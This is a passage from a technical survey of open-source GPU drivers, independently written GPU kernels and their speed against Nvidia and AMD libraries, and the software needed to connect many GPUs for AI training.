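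Panfrost's kernel driver supports Arm's older GPUs. Brezillon, Stone and colleagues describe its successor, Panthor, in *Panthor Status update*. Panthor supports GPUs from Arm's architecture 10 onward. Collabora develops it with Arm's GPU software group, and an Arm engineer is one of its maintainers. The older GPUs need no firmware, but Panthor has to load Arm's firmware on the newer ones, where a small processor runs it and manages the command queues.

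PanVK, the Vulkan driver, became conformant to Vulkan 1.2 on the Mali-G610 in May 2025, and Arm submitted the test results (Faye-Lund, 2025, *PanVK reaches Vulkan 1.2 conformance on Mali G610*). Two months later it had all the features of Vulkan 1.4, a little over six months after its developers stopped calling it experimental. It wasn't yet officially conformant to 1.4, but a later change to Mesa's *Panfrost* indicates that it now is. The next big task was to make PanVK faster, and Faye-Lund (2025), in *PanVK now supports Vulkan 1.4*, hoped to match the speed of Arm's own driver in most real programs.

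The compiler was part of the problem because its developers had written it for Bifrost and then added support for the next generation, Valhall. It split each 64-bit value between two registers, as Bifrost does, which is awkward for GPU kernels that calculate many 64-bit addresses. Ekstrand decided that it needed replacing (*Kraid*, 2026). The new compiler, Kraid, passed all of Vulkan's tests for compute shaders by the end of July, according to Collabora's *Kraid is a now a real compiler* (2026). In October it became the default for Valhall and newer GPUs.

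Support for new chips arrives reasonably quickly. By May 2026, Mesa had added support for the Mali-G1 Pro, from Arm's latest series, but not yet for the faster G1-Premium and G1-Ultra (Larabel, 2026, *Arm Mali G1 Pro Now Working With Open-Source PanVK & Panfrost Drivers*).

### From Freedreno to Turnip on Adreno

Rob Clark began Freedreno, the open driver for Qualcomm's Adreno GPUs, in 2012. It provides OpenGL, and Turnip later added Vulkan. Turnip first became conformant with Vulkan 1.1 on the Adreno 618, when its developers had no hardware documentation, according to *Turnip is Vulkan 1.1 Conformant* by the software company Igalia. Google, Valve and Igalia have since worked on Turnip together, and Qualcomm's engineers now contribute.

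Turnip probably has the widest commercial use of the three Vulkan drivers. Burley (2026) reports that it ships in Google's Qualcomm-based Chromebooks and will be used in Valve's Steam Frame headset. In 2026, Turnip became the first Mesa driver to pass official Vulkan tests on Android. Every proposed change now goes through Android's tests on real Adreno hardware before the developers accept it.

Qualcomm has begun preparing Linux support for its newest laptop chips itself. In May 2026, its engineer Oommen submitted patches for the Adreno X2-185, an 800-series GPU that divides its hardware into four "slices" (*dt-bindings*, 2026). Qualcomm had already published firmware for the Snapdragon X2's GPU in February (*Firmware Upstreamed For Supporting The Qualcomm Snapdragon X2's Adreno GPU*, 2026). Recent Adreno GPUs need such firmware to read commands and manage power, and many devices also require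 a signed program to take the GPU out of its secure mode.

tinygrad has a separate way to use Adreno GPUs, without Freedreno or Turnip. Its QCOM backend prepares the GPU's commands itself and sends them to Qualcomm's Android kernel driver. It supports only the 600 series. The most obvious use is in cars, because comma.ai, a driver-assistance company that George Hotz also founded, sells a computer with an Adreno 630.

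tinygrad's Qualcomm backend can also use data that another program has put on the GPU through OpenCL without copying it. OpenCL hides a buffer's GPU address from programs, but tinygrad's manual shows how to read it at offset 0xA0 of the data structure behind the buffer. The same offset works for images. Avoiding the copy saves time when a camera program passes frames to a neural network, but Qualcomm could break this method by rearranging the structure in a new version of its OpenCL library.

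### What an AI program can use

PyTorch and Apple's MLX framework use Apple GPUs through Metal, which isn't available on Linux, so AI programs on Asahi need Vulkan or OpenCL. llama.cpp, for example, has a Vulkan backend. PanVK and Turnip also support Vulkan compute. Ho's driver doesn't yet support compute shaders because it implements OpenGL versions older than those that introduced them, OpenGL ES 3.1 and desktop OpenGL 4.3. The kernel driver can run compute work, but an ordinary program would have to express its calculations as drawing operations.

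Matrix instructions are optional in Vulkan. The M5 is the first Apple chip with dedicated matrix units in its GPU cores, and Asahi has no GPU driver for it. Ho and Sheth have worked out most of what a user-mode driver for the M5 would need but have not released one.

The developers mostly publish speeds for games, such as Ho's 200 frames per second in Minecraft. For language models, the hardware sets a limit that no driver can exceed. An M1 reads memory at about 68 GB/s, so with the 3.5 GB model used earlier to compare Vulkan and CUDA, it can generate at most

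68 / 3.5 ≈ 19 tokens per second.

That is fast enough for one person to chat with. But the M1's GPU can do only about 2.6 trillion operations per second, so the 512-token prompt from the same comparison would take at least 2.8 seconds, compared with 23 milliseconds on an A100.

The M2 Ultra, the largest Apple chip that Asahi supports, has up to 192 GB of memory, as much as an MI300X. But its memory bandwidth is 800 GB/s, compared with 5,300 GB/s for the MI300X. The M2 Ultra's GPU can do about 27 trillion operations per second, while the MI300X's matrix units can do about 1,300 trillion at half precision.

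Connecting several Macs doesn't make up the difference. Asahi recently gained networking over Thunderbolt, which carries at most 5 GB/s (40 gigabits per second) in each direction on these machines. An Nvidia H100 can exchange 450 GB/s in each direction with the other GPUs in its server. A few people can write a conformant driver for an undocumented GPU, but none of these projects has had to make thousands of fast GPUs work together on one training run.

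## Do independently written GPU kernels match the vendors' libraries?

Independently written GPU kernels can match the vendors' libraries in matrix multiplication and attention, the two heaviest operations in AI training, but usually only when specialists have tuned them for one chip. Kernels produced by general-purpose compilers such as Triton can be much slower on the newest GPUs. Almost all the fast open code for Nvidia's chips also relies on ptxas, Nvidia's closed assembler, so its speed doesn't show that a stack without ptxas would be as fast.

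### Where training time goes

One layer of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, has about 202 million weights. For each token, the layer's matrix multiplications require one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about 405 million operations in total.

The layer also performs attention, in which each token draws information from the tokens before it. In a text of N tokens, the average token has about N/2 others before it. Each of these takes 4,096 multiply-adds to score and another 4,096 to use, so attention adds

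4 × 4,096 × N/2 operations per token.

That is 34 million operations, or 8 per cent of the total, for a text of 4,096 tokens, and 268 million, or 40 per cent, for one of 32,768. The remaining steps, such as normalisation, need well under 1 per cent of the operations but take a larger share of the time, because the GPU has to read and write large arrays to do very little arithmetic.

Programmers usually judge a GPU kernel by its share of peak, which is its speed divided by the chip's maximum. Multiplying two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices takes

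2 × 8,192³ ≈ 1.1 trillion operations,

or 1.1 milliseconds at 1,000 TFLOPS. Nvidia's B200, a data-centre Blackwell GPU, has a peak of 2,250 TFLOPS for 16-bit numbers and could in theory finish in 0.49 milliseconds. A kernel that takes twice as long reaches 50 per cent of peak. Even the best kernels fall well short of 100 per cent, partly because the tensor cores sometimes have to wait for data.

### Matrix multiplication

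*Evaluating CUDA Tile for AI Workloads on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs* (Yadav, Zhao and Kumar, 2026) compared Triton with cuBLAS on three Nvidia GPUs. *HipKittens* (Hu, Wadsworth and colleagues, 2025) tested two sets of C++ building blocks for writing fast kernels: ThunderKittens for Nvidia GPUs and HipKittens for AMD GPUs. The paper compared ThunderKittens with CUTLASS, Nvidia's open collection of matrix kernels. The table gives the results for 8,192 × 8,192 matrices in bfloat16.

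| Independent code | GPU | TFLOPS | Time (ms) | Vendor's code in the same test | Share of vendor's speed | Final compiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triton | H100 NVL | 385 | 2.86 | cuBLAS, 509 | 76% | ptxas |
| Triton | RTX PRO 6000 | 390 | 2.82 | cuBLAS, 385 | 101% | ptxas |
| Triton | B200 | 1,033 | 1.06 | cuBLAS, 1,672 | 62% | ptxas |
| ThunderKittens | B200 | 1,538 | 0.71 | CUTLASS, 1,570 | 98% | ptxas |
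| HipKittens | AMD MI355X | 1,610 | 0.68 | AMD's assembly kernels | About equal | AMD's open compiler |

Triton's speed relative to cuBLAS depends on the size of the matrices as well as the chip. On the H100, Triton reached 98 per cent of cuBLAS's speed on 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, but on the B200 it did not exceed 70 per cent at any of the four square sizes.

The B200 is harder to program because its tensor cores have their own memory and can work on one multiplication for two thread blocks at once. Yadav and colleagues let Triton try 18 settings but didn't otherwise tune it for each chip. ThunderKittens leaves more of these choices to the programmer. Nvidia's own high-level system, CUDA Tile, reached 876 TFLOPS on the B200, which was slower than Triton. So the main advantage of cuBLAS is probably its tuning, and not simply access to Nvidia's compilers.

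cuBLAS is also not always the fastest option. In half precision on the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, Triton beat it by 22 per cent. Unusual shapes can produce larger gaps. *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026) examines double-precision multiplications for a physics simulation on Nvidia's GB200. For one narrow matrix, cuBLAS chose a tile that was too wide and threw away much of the work. It took 355 microseconds, while a CUTLASS kernel with a matching tile took 89. For larger problems the two were within 2 per cent of each other, because cuBLAS was itself running kernels generated from CUTLASS. Some of the closed library's speed therefore comes from code that anyone can read.

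### Attention

A simple attention program calculates a score for every pair of tokens and stores them all. For 32,768 tokens, each attention head (one of the parallel attention calculations in a layer) has about 1.1 billion scores, which take up 2.1 GB at two bytes each. FlashAttention, a widely used open program, calculates the scores in tiles and never stores them all at once.

On Blackwell the matrix multiplications are no longer the only bottleneck. Attention also needs an exponential for each score, to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1. In each clock cycle, one of the B200's streaming multiprocessors can do 8,192 matrix operations but only 16 exponentials. A tile of 128 by 128 scores, with 128 numbers per token in each head, takes

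4 × 128³ / 8,192 = 1,024 cycles

for the matrix work and

128² / 16 = 1,024 cycles

for the exponentials. A kernel that does one after the other would leave the tensor cores idle half the time.

*FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) calculates exponentials for one tile while the tensor cores work on another. It also moves 10 to 25 per cent of the exponentials to the ordinary arithmetic units, which approximate them with a polynomial. On a B200 in 16-bit precision, it reached up to 1,613 TFLOPS, or 71 per cent of peak. In the forward pass, with 128 numbers per head, it was 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of Nvidia's cuDNN and 2.1 to 2.7 times as fast as Triton. Nvidia has since put many of the same techniques into cuDNN, which now performs about as well.

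FlashAttention-4 is only partly independent. One of its developers worked at Nvidia, and it is written in CuTe-DSL, an Nvidia language that compiles to PTX and then uses ptxas.

Triton programmers have since caught up by taking over more of the scheduling. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) uses TLX, an extension of Triton that lets programmers control on-chip memory and what each warp does. Its code was on average 7.3 per cent faster than FlashAttention-4 on a B200 in bfloat16, with a head dimension of 128 and sequences of 1,024 to 32,768 tokens.

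Most of that gain came from non-causal attention, in which every token can use every other token. Models that write text use causal attention, in which a token can use only earlier ones. With causal attention, the new code was 1.5 per cent slower in the forward pass and 8 per cent faster in the backward pass, which calculates gradients. The new code was also less accurate in the non-causal tests, where the largest relative error in one of the gradients was 1.5 per cent, about six times FlashAttention-4's. Stashuk and colleagues have not released the code.

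The choice of baseline can change the result more than any of these techniques. Yadav and colleagues measured 163 TFLOPS for cuDNN's causal attention at 4,096 tokens on a B200. Stashuk and colleagues measured an average of 960 TFLOPS for cuDNN's non-causal forward pass, also on a B200. The workloads differ, but not by enough to explain a sixfold gap. Yadav and colleagues called cuDNN through PyTorch, which may have selected a slower kernel. A claim to beat cuDNN is therefore hard to interpret unless it gives the cuDNN version and the speed measured for it.

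### AMD's assembly kernels

AMD's fastest kernels are in its AITER library, the most important parts of which its engineers wrote in assembly. AMD used AITER's assembly kernels for 4-bit matrix multiplication in its entry for the MLPerf Training 6.0 benchmark. A Stanford team that included several AMD employees developed HipKittens to try to reach the same speed in C++.

The usual kernel design for Nvidia GPUs did not work well on AMD's. On Nvidia's chips, some groups of threads, called warps, only load data while others calculate, and the loading groups can give up most of their registers. AMD's hardware divides the registers equally, so the loading groups hold registers that they barely use. With this design, HipKittens could fit only a 192 by 256 tile of the result and reached 1,278 TFLOPS on the MI355X. When every group both loaded and calculated, HipKittens could fit a 256 by 256 tile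 and reached 1,610 TFLOPS.

The order of the tiles also affects speed, because the MI355X consists of eight smaller chips, each with its own cache. For 14,592 × 14,592 matrices, going through the tiles row by row gave 900 TFLOPS. Grouping them so that neighbouring tiles shared a cache gave 1,068 TFLOPS, 19 per cent more.

HipKittens was 1.3 to 3 times as fast as Triton at matrix multiplication. In 8-bit precision, it reached 3,222 TFLOPS with a 48-line main loop and 3,327 with a longer one. In a separate test, AMD measured about 3,130 TFLOPS for its own hipBLASLt library when multiplying 8,192-by-8,192 matrices.

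In the backward pass of attention, HipKittens at first reached 855 TFLOPS for 4,096 tokens, compared with 1,018 for AMD's assembly. AMD's C++ compiler prevented matrix instructions from reading half of the registers directly, so the program had to copy the data first. Hu and colleagues bypassed the compiler's register assignment and raised the speed to 1,024 TFLOPS. With 8,192 tokens, HipKittens reached 1,091 TFLOPS, 7 per cent behind AMD. For grouped-query attention, a variant that saves memory, its backward pass was 1.8 to 2.5 times as fast as the alternatives, because AMD had optimised that case less well.

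Hu and colleagues also used their kernels to train two small models, with 1 billion and 110 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens. The models were as good as those trained with PyTorch's and AITER's kernels. Training a model is better evidence of usable code than benchmarking one operation. According to the cloud company Spheron, HipKittens became an official part of AITER in March 2026.

There is no established comparison between tinygrad's generated kernels and the vendors' libraries. By late 2025, tinygrad's developers were working on reproducing HipKittens's methods. They had not added the technique of having some warps load data while others calculate, which matters little on AMD's chips but a great deal on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs.

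### Kernels written by AI

AI systems have improved quickly at writing GPU kernels. The Decoder reported that in an earlier Stanford project, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote CUDA kernels that beat PyTorch at several operations. These were mostly in 32-bit precision, which large training runs seldom use for their main calculations. CloudRift's *Outperforming vLLM and Llama.cpp on Gemma4-12B* notes that in half precision, the project's kernels reached only 52 per cent of PyTorch's speed in matrix multiplication and 9 per cent in attention.

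doubleAI's *WarpSpeed approaches Speed of Light on Blackwell* (May 2026) reported much stronger results on SOL-ExecBench, an Nvidia benchmark of 235 GPU kernels from models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. After searching for a day, doubleAI's system beat Nvidia's optimised PyTorch code on 90 per cent of the kernels and was 2.24 times as fast on average.

Kernels can also gain speed by combining operations, so a 2.24-fold speedup doesn't mean that AI can multiply matrices 2.24 times as fast as cuBLAS, which already reaches 74 per cent of peak on a B200. AMD's *Optimizing GEMM + Activation on CDNA4 with TLX* describes a matrix multiplication followed by a "gate", which multiplies the result by another array. PyTorch usually writes the first result to the GPU's main memory and reads it back for the gate. A combined kernel avoids both transfers, so it can be faster overall even if its matrix multiplication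 is not.

A whole model can need kernels for hundreds of shapes, each tuned for a particular GPU, so fast individual kernels are also not enough. CloudRift found that tuning them all could take weeks for one model on one card. But the work suits AI agents, because they can measure the speed of each attempt and compare its output with a known answer.

### Nvidia kernels without ptxas

There is much less evidence about kernels that avoid Nvidia's compiler entirely. The speeds for CUDA++ were measured with small probe programs on a desktop chip, basalt keeps ptxas's instruction order, and the hand-written assembly that beat cuDNN in 2020 was written for Volta and Turing GPUs. None of these shows that an independent compiler can match cuBLAS on an H100 or B200.

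Outsiders can, however, improve on ptxas's output. *CuAsmRL* does this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. It takes a kernel that Triton and ptxas have already optimised and disassembles it into readable SASS. The learning program then repeatedly picks a memory-access instruction and swaps it with the one above or below, while checks on the dependencies between instructions rule out unsafe swaps. After each swap, CuAsmRL reassembles the kernel, times it on a GPU and gives a positive reward if the swap made it faster.

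On Ampere GPUs, this made kernels for language models 9 per cent faster on average and 26 per cent faster at most. The best order can change with the tile size or data type, so a user has to repeat the search for each new version of a kernel.

### Scheduling marks that nvcc never emits

Nvidia's libraries also use hardware features that its ordinary compiler doesn't offer. In *Dissecting an Unexplored SASS Control-Code Field*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied three bits of the control code that earlier researchers had thought were only reuse flags. In arithmetic instructions, the bits are reuse flags unless the yield bit is set. In that case, and in all other instructions, they can hold one of four marks: EXEMPT, START, TILE or END.

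The researchers searched 25,806 compiled files. EXEMPT appeared 503,175 times in Nvidia's closed libraries, including in cuBLAS's matrix kernels. cuDNN contained 2,085 pairs of START and END, and TILE never appeared. Code that nvcc had compiled for PyTorch, FlashAttention, vLLM and llama.cpp did not contain EXEMPT, START, END or TILE.

EXEMPT concerns barriers, the points where the warps of a thread block wait for one another before they exchange data. A warp that arrives early can continue with simple arithmetic but must stop at most other instructions, such as memory loads. EXEMPT lets a marked instruction run while the warp is still waiting.

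Wang and colleagues measured this on an H20, a Hopper GPU that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. One warp reached a barrier 1,081 cycles before another and then had to load two values and store them in shared memory. Without marks, the early warp started the loads at cycles 1,083 and 1,087 and the store at cycle 1,816. With EXEMPT on both loads, it started them at cycles 39 and 43, and the data had arrived by cycle 802. The store could then start as soon as the barrier had cleared, at cycle 1,083, which was 733 cycles earlier than without the marks.

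The mark is safe only if no other warp could change the data in the meantime. Otherwise, the early load could read an old value. EXEMPT also helps only when the GPU has no other work to run. In one test, each warp added up rows from a table. When every warp had 32 rows, the marks had no effect. When 90 per cent of the jobs had 16 rows and the rest had 176, the average was still 32, but most warps had to wait for a few slow ones, and EXEMPT made the kernel 31.9 per cent faster.

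The other three marks control a warp's priority. START raises it above that of other warps until END returns it to normal. TILE followed by END lowers it below that of the others until another TILE restores it. cuDNN uses START and END to let a warp issue a batch of 4 to 16 loads without interruption.

Lower priority can be useful because the hardware normally prioritises older thread blocks. The older blocks finish early, and the few that remain may not have enough warps to keep the GPU busy while they wait for memory. Wang and colleagues put TILE and END at the start of each loop in a program that prices financial options. The 16 thread blocks then advanced together and finished in 36,200 cycles instead of 43,800.

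To apply the marks to existing programs, the researchers wrote a tool that runs after ptxas. It changes only the control codes, without adding, removing or moving instructions. After each barrier, it marks instructions until it reaches one that might conflict with other warps. It adds TILE and END only to kernels that meet certain conditions, such as having at least two thread blocks on each streaming multiprocessor.

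| Test | Marks | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Table sums with uneven jobs, H20 | EXEMPT | 31.9% |
| Option pricing, H20 | TILE and END | 21% |
| Mixture-of-experts kernel in vLLM, H20 | EXEMPT, TILE and END | 5.4% |
| Matrix kernel in llama.cpp, H20 | EXEMPT | 4.7% |
| Whole model in llama.cpp, 32 texts at once, H20 | EXEMPT | 3.6% |
| Whole model in llama.cpp, reading a prompt, best of six GPUs | EXEMPT | 1.6% |

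The altered programs passed all 18,505 of llama.cpp's tests and gave the same results as the originals on 10,267 tests for vLLM. The gains on whole models are small but require almost nothing from the user.

Wang and colleagues did not test training. Their closest test was reading a prompt, where the gain was at most 1.6 per cent. The marks are therefore unlikely to explain much of cuBLAS's lead over Triton on the B200, though removing them from cuBLAS would test this more directly. Independent assemblers can also set these bits, so developers who write their own SASS can use features that nvcc's users don't get.

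### What a slower kernel costs

Suppose matrix multiplication and attention take 70 per cent of a training step with the vendor's kernels. If independent kernels run at 80 per cent of the vendor's speed and nothing else changes, the step takes

0.7 / 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.175

times as long, or 17.5 per cent longer. A training run of 100 days would take 117.5 days, or the developer would need about 17.5 per cent more GPUs to finish on time, assuming that the extra ones were fully effective.

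At 98 per cent of the vendor's speed, which ThunderKittens reaches on the B200, the step would take only 1.4 per cent longer, compared with 43 per cent longer at Triton's 62 per cent. For a job that costs $1 billion in cluster time, that difference is more than $400 million, far more than the cost of employing a team of specialists to tune the kernels.

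## What makes it hard to connect many GPUs without vendor software?

Most of the difficulty is in the low-level software that gives one GPU access to another's memory, configures the switches between GPUs and lets network cards read GPU memory directly. Nvidia keeps some of this software closed. The code that runs on top of it to add up numbers across several GPUs is fairly easy to write. The largest known test of an independent driver used eight GPUs in one server.

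### Why GPUs have to exchange data

In data parallelism, the simplest way to train on many GPUs, every GPU has a full copy of the model and processes different text. Each GPU calculates its own gradients, which indicate how the weights should change. The GPUs must then add their gradients together, an operation called an all-reduce, so that their copies of the model stay identical.

Other ways of dividing the work need other collective operations. If each GPU stores only part of a layer, an all-gather assembles the whole layer on every GPU. In a mixture-of-experts model, an all-to-all sends each token to the GPUs that hold its experts. *allreduce from scratch* builds all these operations from two primitives, sending data to one GPU and receiving it from another.

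A common method for the all-reduce arranges the GPUs in a ring, in which each one sends only to the next. Suppose GPUs A, B and C each have three gradients, and A sends to B, B to C, and C to A:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3 | 10, 20, 30 | 100, 200, 300 |
| After step 1 (add) | 1, 2, 303 | 11, 20, 30 | 100, 220, 300 |
| After step 2 (add) | 1, 222, 303 | 11, 20, 333 | 111, 220, 300 |
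| After step 3 (copy) | 111, 222, 303 | 11, 222, 333 | 111, 220, 333 |
| After step 4 (copy) | 111, 222, 333 | 111, 222, 333 | 111, 222, 333 |

In each step, every GPU sends one third of its data. After two steps of adding, each GPU has one finished sum, and two more steps copy the sums to the other GPUs.

With N GPUs and S bytes of data, there are N − 1 steps of adding and N − 1 of copying, and each GPU sends S/N bytes per step. It therefore sends

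2(N − 1)/N × S

bytes in total. A model with 8 billion parameters has 16 GB of gradients at two bytes each, so on eight GPUs each one sends

2 × 7/8 × 16 = 28 GB.

This takes about 62 milliseconds at 450 GB/s, the speed of an H100's links to the other GPUs in its server, and 560 milliseconds at 50 GB/s, the speed of a 400-gigabit network card.

Suppose each GPU processes 8,192 tokens per training step. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, or 393 trillion per step, which takes about one second at 400 TFLOPS. The all-reduce would add 6 per cent to the step at the higher speed and 57 per cent at the lower one. Programs can hide part of this time by summing the gradients of some layers while still calculating those of others.

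Adding GPUs to a ring barely increases the traffic per GPU, because 2(N − 1)/N never reaches 2. But the number of steps grows from 14 with eight GPUs to 510 with 256. *A Practical Guide to Communication Libraries on AMD GPUs*, by Bouteiller, Derochie and colleagues, compares the ring with a tree, in which GPUs pass partial sums up to a root and the result back down. A tree needs 16 steps for 256 GPUs but sends slightly more data. Communication libraries therefore choose between the two based on the size of the data and the number of GPUs.

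### Open and closed parts

Both vendors publish the library that performs the collective operations, but the libraries depend on other software:

| Job | Nvidia | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Perform collective operations | NCCL (open) | RCCL (open) |
| Give a program access to another GPU's memory | libcuda (closed), kernel driver (open) | HIP, ROCr and amdgpu (all open) |
| Set up the links between GPUs | Kernel driver (open), firmware (closed) | amdgpu (open), firmware (closed) |
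| Configure switches between GPUs | Fabric Manager and NVLSM (closed) | No switches in servers up to the MI355X |
| Let network cards reach GPU memory | nvidia-peermem and kernel driver (open) | amdgpu (open) |

### Peer-to-peer transfer on Nvidia GPUs

In a peer-to-peer transfer, one GPU reads or writes another's memory without a detour through the CPU's memory. Training software usually runs a separate process for each GPU, so one process has to obtain access to memory that belongs to another. Sul, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *One Kernel for All Your GPUs*, describe the most flexible way to do this:

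1. The owner allocates GPU memory through libcuda, typically in multiples of 2 MB on a B200.
2. It exports the memory as a file descriptor, a number that Linux normally uses to identify an open file.
3. It sends the descriptor to the other process through a local socket.
4. The other process imports the memory through libcuda and maps it to an address of its own.

From then on, a GPU kernel can use that address as if the memory were local. The exchange between processes can take hundreds of milliseconds, so the program has to complete it before training starts. A project that replaces libcuda must reproduce these steps with ioctls, though its developers can read the open kernel driver that receives them.

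Nvidia's driver blocks peer-to-peer transfers on its consumer GeForce cards. *Patching NVIDIA's Driver and vLLM to Enable P2P on Consumer GPUs* (2026) reports that the hardware supports these transfers and describes modified open kernel modules that remove the block. *Why bother with NCCL P2P?* (2025) describes a setup with RTX 4090 cards that also used modified modules but required changes to some firmware and boot settings as well.

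If peer-to-peer transfer isn't available, NCCL sends the data through the CPU's memory. The slowdown can be small. *Dual RTX 5090 TP=2* compared the two methods on a pair of RTX 5090s running a language model and found peer-to-peer transfer 2.7 per cent faster. It timed each setting only once, so the difference may be noise. Training moves far more data than this test did and could benefit more from peer-to-peer transfer.

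### NVLink and its switches

NVLink is Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs. Switch chips called NVSwitches connect every GPU in a server to every other, with four chips in a server with eight H100s and two in a server with eight B200s.

Since the Hopper generation, the switches have also been able to add numbers. Each GPU sends its gradients once and receives the finished sum, which cuts the 28 GB in the earlier example to 16 GB and the time at 450 GB/s to about 36 milliseconds. To use this feature, a program creates a "multicast object" through libcuda, registers every GPU with it and attaches memory from each one. It then uses special PTX instructions to perform the additions.

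The switches also need their own software. NVIDIA (2019, last revised September 2026) describes Fabric Manager, a background service that joins the memory of all the GPUs into one network and helps the driver initialise them. On H100 servers, Fabric Manager also sets the routes through the switches. On B200 servers, a separate program called NVLSM sets those routes, and Fabric Manager sets the routes on the GPUs. Nvidia distributes both as compiled programs.

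Fabric Manager works only with Nvidia's driver. When it starts, it checks the version of the kernel driver and exits if the two are incompatible. Since driver release 620, it has also needed a library that comes with the GPU driver. If an administrator stops Fabric Manager, the network loses its state, and every GPU on it needs a reset before work can resume.

Projects that replace only libcuda, such as CUDA++, could leave all this in place. A new kernel driver would have to imitate Nvidia's closely enough for Fabric Manager to work with it, or its developers would have to configure the switches themselves. That would be harder on a B200 server, where the host reaches the switches through a network chip on the GPU board rather than as ordinary PCI Express devices. The host manages them with a system that Nvidia adapted from its InfiniBand network switches.

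Nvidia's larger systems connect 72 GPUs in a rack through NVLink. Nvidia's *High-Speed Fabric Management* describes another set of programs for these systems, called NMX, which monitors the switches and can divide the GPUs into isolated groups. An independent stack for a whole rack would need to replace NMX or work with it.

### Network cards that read GPU memory

Data leaving the server or rack travels through network cards. With GPUDirect RDMA, the sending card reads directly from its GPU's memory, and the receiving card writes directly to its GPU's memory. Without it, each end has to make an extra copy in the CPU's memory.

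The network card needs the memory to stay at a fixed physical address during the transfer. Linux has built-in functions that ensure this for ordinary memory. For GPU memory, the card's driver must instead call functions in Nvidia's kernel driver, according to Nvidia's *Developing a Linux Kernel Module using GPUDirect RDMA*. Nvidia's *GPUDirect RDMA Peer Memory Client* explains that the nvidia-peermem module connects those functions to the software for InfiniBand cards.

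Although this code is open, a replacement kernel driver would still have to offer equivalent functions. Linux could make that easier by handling GPU memory in a standard way. Nvidia's engineers proposed patches for this in December 2024, and Phoronix's *NVIDIA Posts Linux Patches For GPU Direct RDMA For Device Private Pages* reported that the patches included support in Nouveau. The Nouveau support was mainly a demonstration, since Linux's rules require some open-source code to use such a feature.

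### What NCCL does

NCCL finds out how the GPUs are connected, chooses an algorithm and splits the data into channels. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen et al., 2025) explains that each channel runs as a thread block on its own streaming multiprocessor, because a single multiprocessor could not keep a fast link busy.

NCCL also has to let the receiver know when data is ready, and it has three protocols for this:

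| Protocol | Method | Delay per transfer | Share of peak bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Sends a large chunk, then signals that it is complete | About 6 microseconds | Nearly all |
| LL | Adds a 4-byte flag to every 4 bytes of data | About 1 microsecond | 25–50% |
| LL128 | Adds an 8-byte flag to every 120 bytes of data | About 2 microseconds | About 95% |

The delays matter most when many GPUs exchange small amounts of data. With the Simple protocol, the 510 steps of a ring of 256 GPUs would take about 3 milliseconds even with almost no data to send, while the 16 steps of a tree would take about 0.1 milliseconds.

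LL128 looks like the best compromise, but it works only if the hardware never splits or reorders a 128-byte write. Otherwise the flag could arrive before the data, and the receiver would add the wrong numbers without detecting the error. NCCL turns LL128 off on machines that can't guarantee this. NCCL itself won't run without libcuda, but its source code shows which machines those are, which anyone writing a replacement needs to know.

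### RCCL and AMD's links

AMD built RCCL from NCCL's source code and kept the same function names, so programs can switch between them easily. AMD's open kernel driver, amdgpu, gets the layout of the links between GPUs from a closed program on AMD's security processor.

AMD's servers need no equivalent of Fabric Manager because they have no switches between the GPUs. Each MI300X has seven links, one to each of the other GPUs in its server. Bouteiller and colleagues give the theoretical speed of a link as 64 GB/s in each direction and the measured speed as about 46 GB/s.

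The communication library has to do more to use these links well. With NVSwitch, a ring can visit the GPUs in any order and still use all the bandwidth. On an MI300X server, a single ring uses only one of each GPU's seven outgoing links, so the 28 GB would take about 610 milliseconds. RCCL runs seven rings at once, ordered so that no two use the same link in the same direction. One ring visits GPUs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and another visits 1, 3, 5, 4, 6, 8, 7 and 2. Together, the seven rings provide 322 GB/s and cut the time to about 87 milliseconds. In a sample test, RCCL processed gradients at 179.9 GB/s. At that rate, 16 GB would take 89 milliseconds.

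RCCL's developers chose such orders by hand for many server designs. When RCCL starts, it uses the stored orders if the machine matches one of those designs. Otherwise it searches for good routes.

In large clusters, network switches often assign each stream of data to a path by a fixed formula, so several heavy streams can end up on the same cable while other cables are idle. A new feature in RCCL measures how long data takes to arrive and moves traffic away from slow paths. In a test with two servers, this made all-to-all operations up to 1.7 times as fast. An independent library could copy the method, but its developers would need access to a large cluster to tune it.

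AMD's disadvantage in link speed is greater between servers than within them. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *AMD Advancing AI*, calculated that the links in a server with eight Nvidia B200s are 1.6 times as fast as those in one with eight AMD MI355Xs. Beyond eight GPUs, the MI355X has to use a network card at 50 GB/s, while GPUs in Nvidia's 72-GPU rack still connect at 900 GB/s, 18 times as fast. They expected AMD's next series, the MI400, to connect 72 GPUs through Ethernet switches. AMD's racks will then also need software to manage switches, and whether AMD makes that software open source matters for independent projects.

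### How tinygrad moves data

tinygrad doesn't use NCCL or RCCL. It breaks a collective operation into copies between GPUs and GPU kernels that add the pieces, and it puts both into its own command queues. Its signals make each GPU wait for its neighbour's piece before adding it. With the AM driver, the cards' shared address space makes the copies simple to set up.

The machine has to meet several conditions for this to work:

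- **PCI Express lanes.** Radeon cards, and Nvidia's recent GeForce cards, have no faster link. A typical desktop processor has too few lanes for two cards at full speed, so the author of *Two AMD 7900XTX GPUs in a Tinygrad-Based Training Workstation* got eight lanes per card instead of 16. Tiny Corp builds its tinybox computers around server processors and gives every GPU 16 lanes.
- **A large memory window.** By default, other devices may see only 256 MB of a GPU's memory at a time. The owner may have to turn on a BIOS setting called Resizable BAR to expose all of it.
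- **Kernel options.** With amdgpu, the owner of the two Radeon cards had to rebuild Linux with two options, DMABUF_MOVE_NOTIFY and HSA_AMD_P2P, before the cards could exchange data. They then trained a small image classifier twice as fast as one card.
- **No IOMMU.** AM needs this protection turned off for transfers between cards.

GeForce owners also need modified kernel modules, and tinygrad's developers released a version for the RTX 4090 in 2024.

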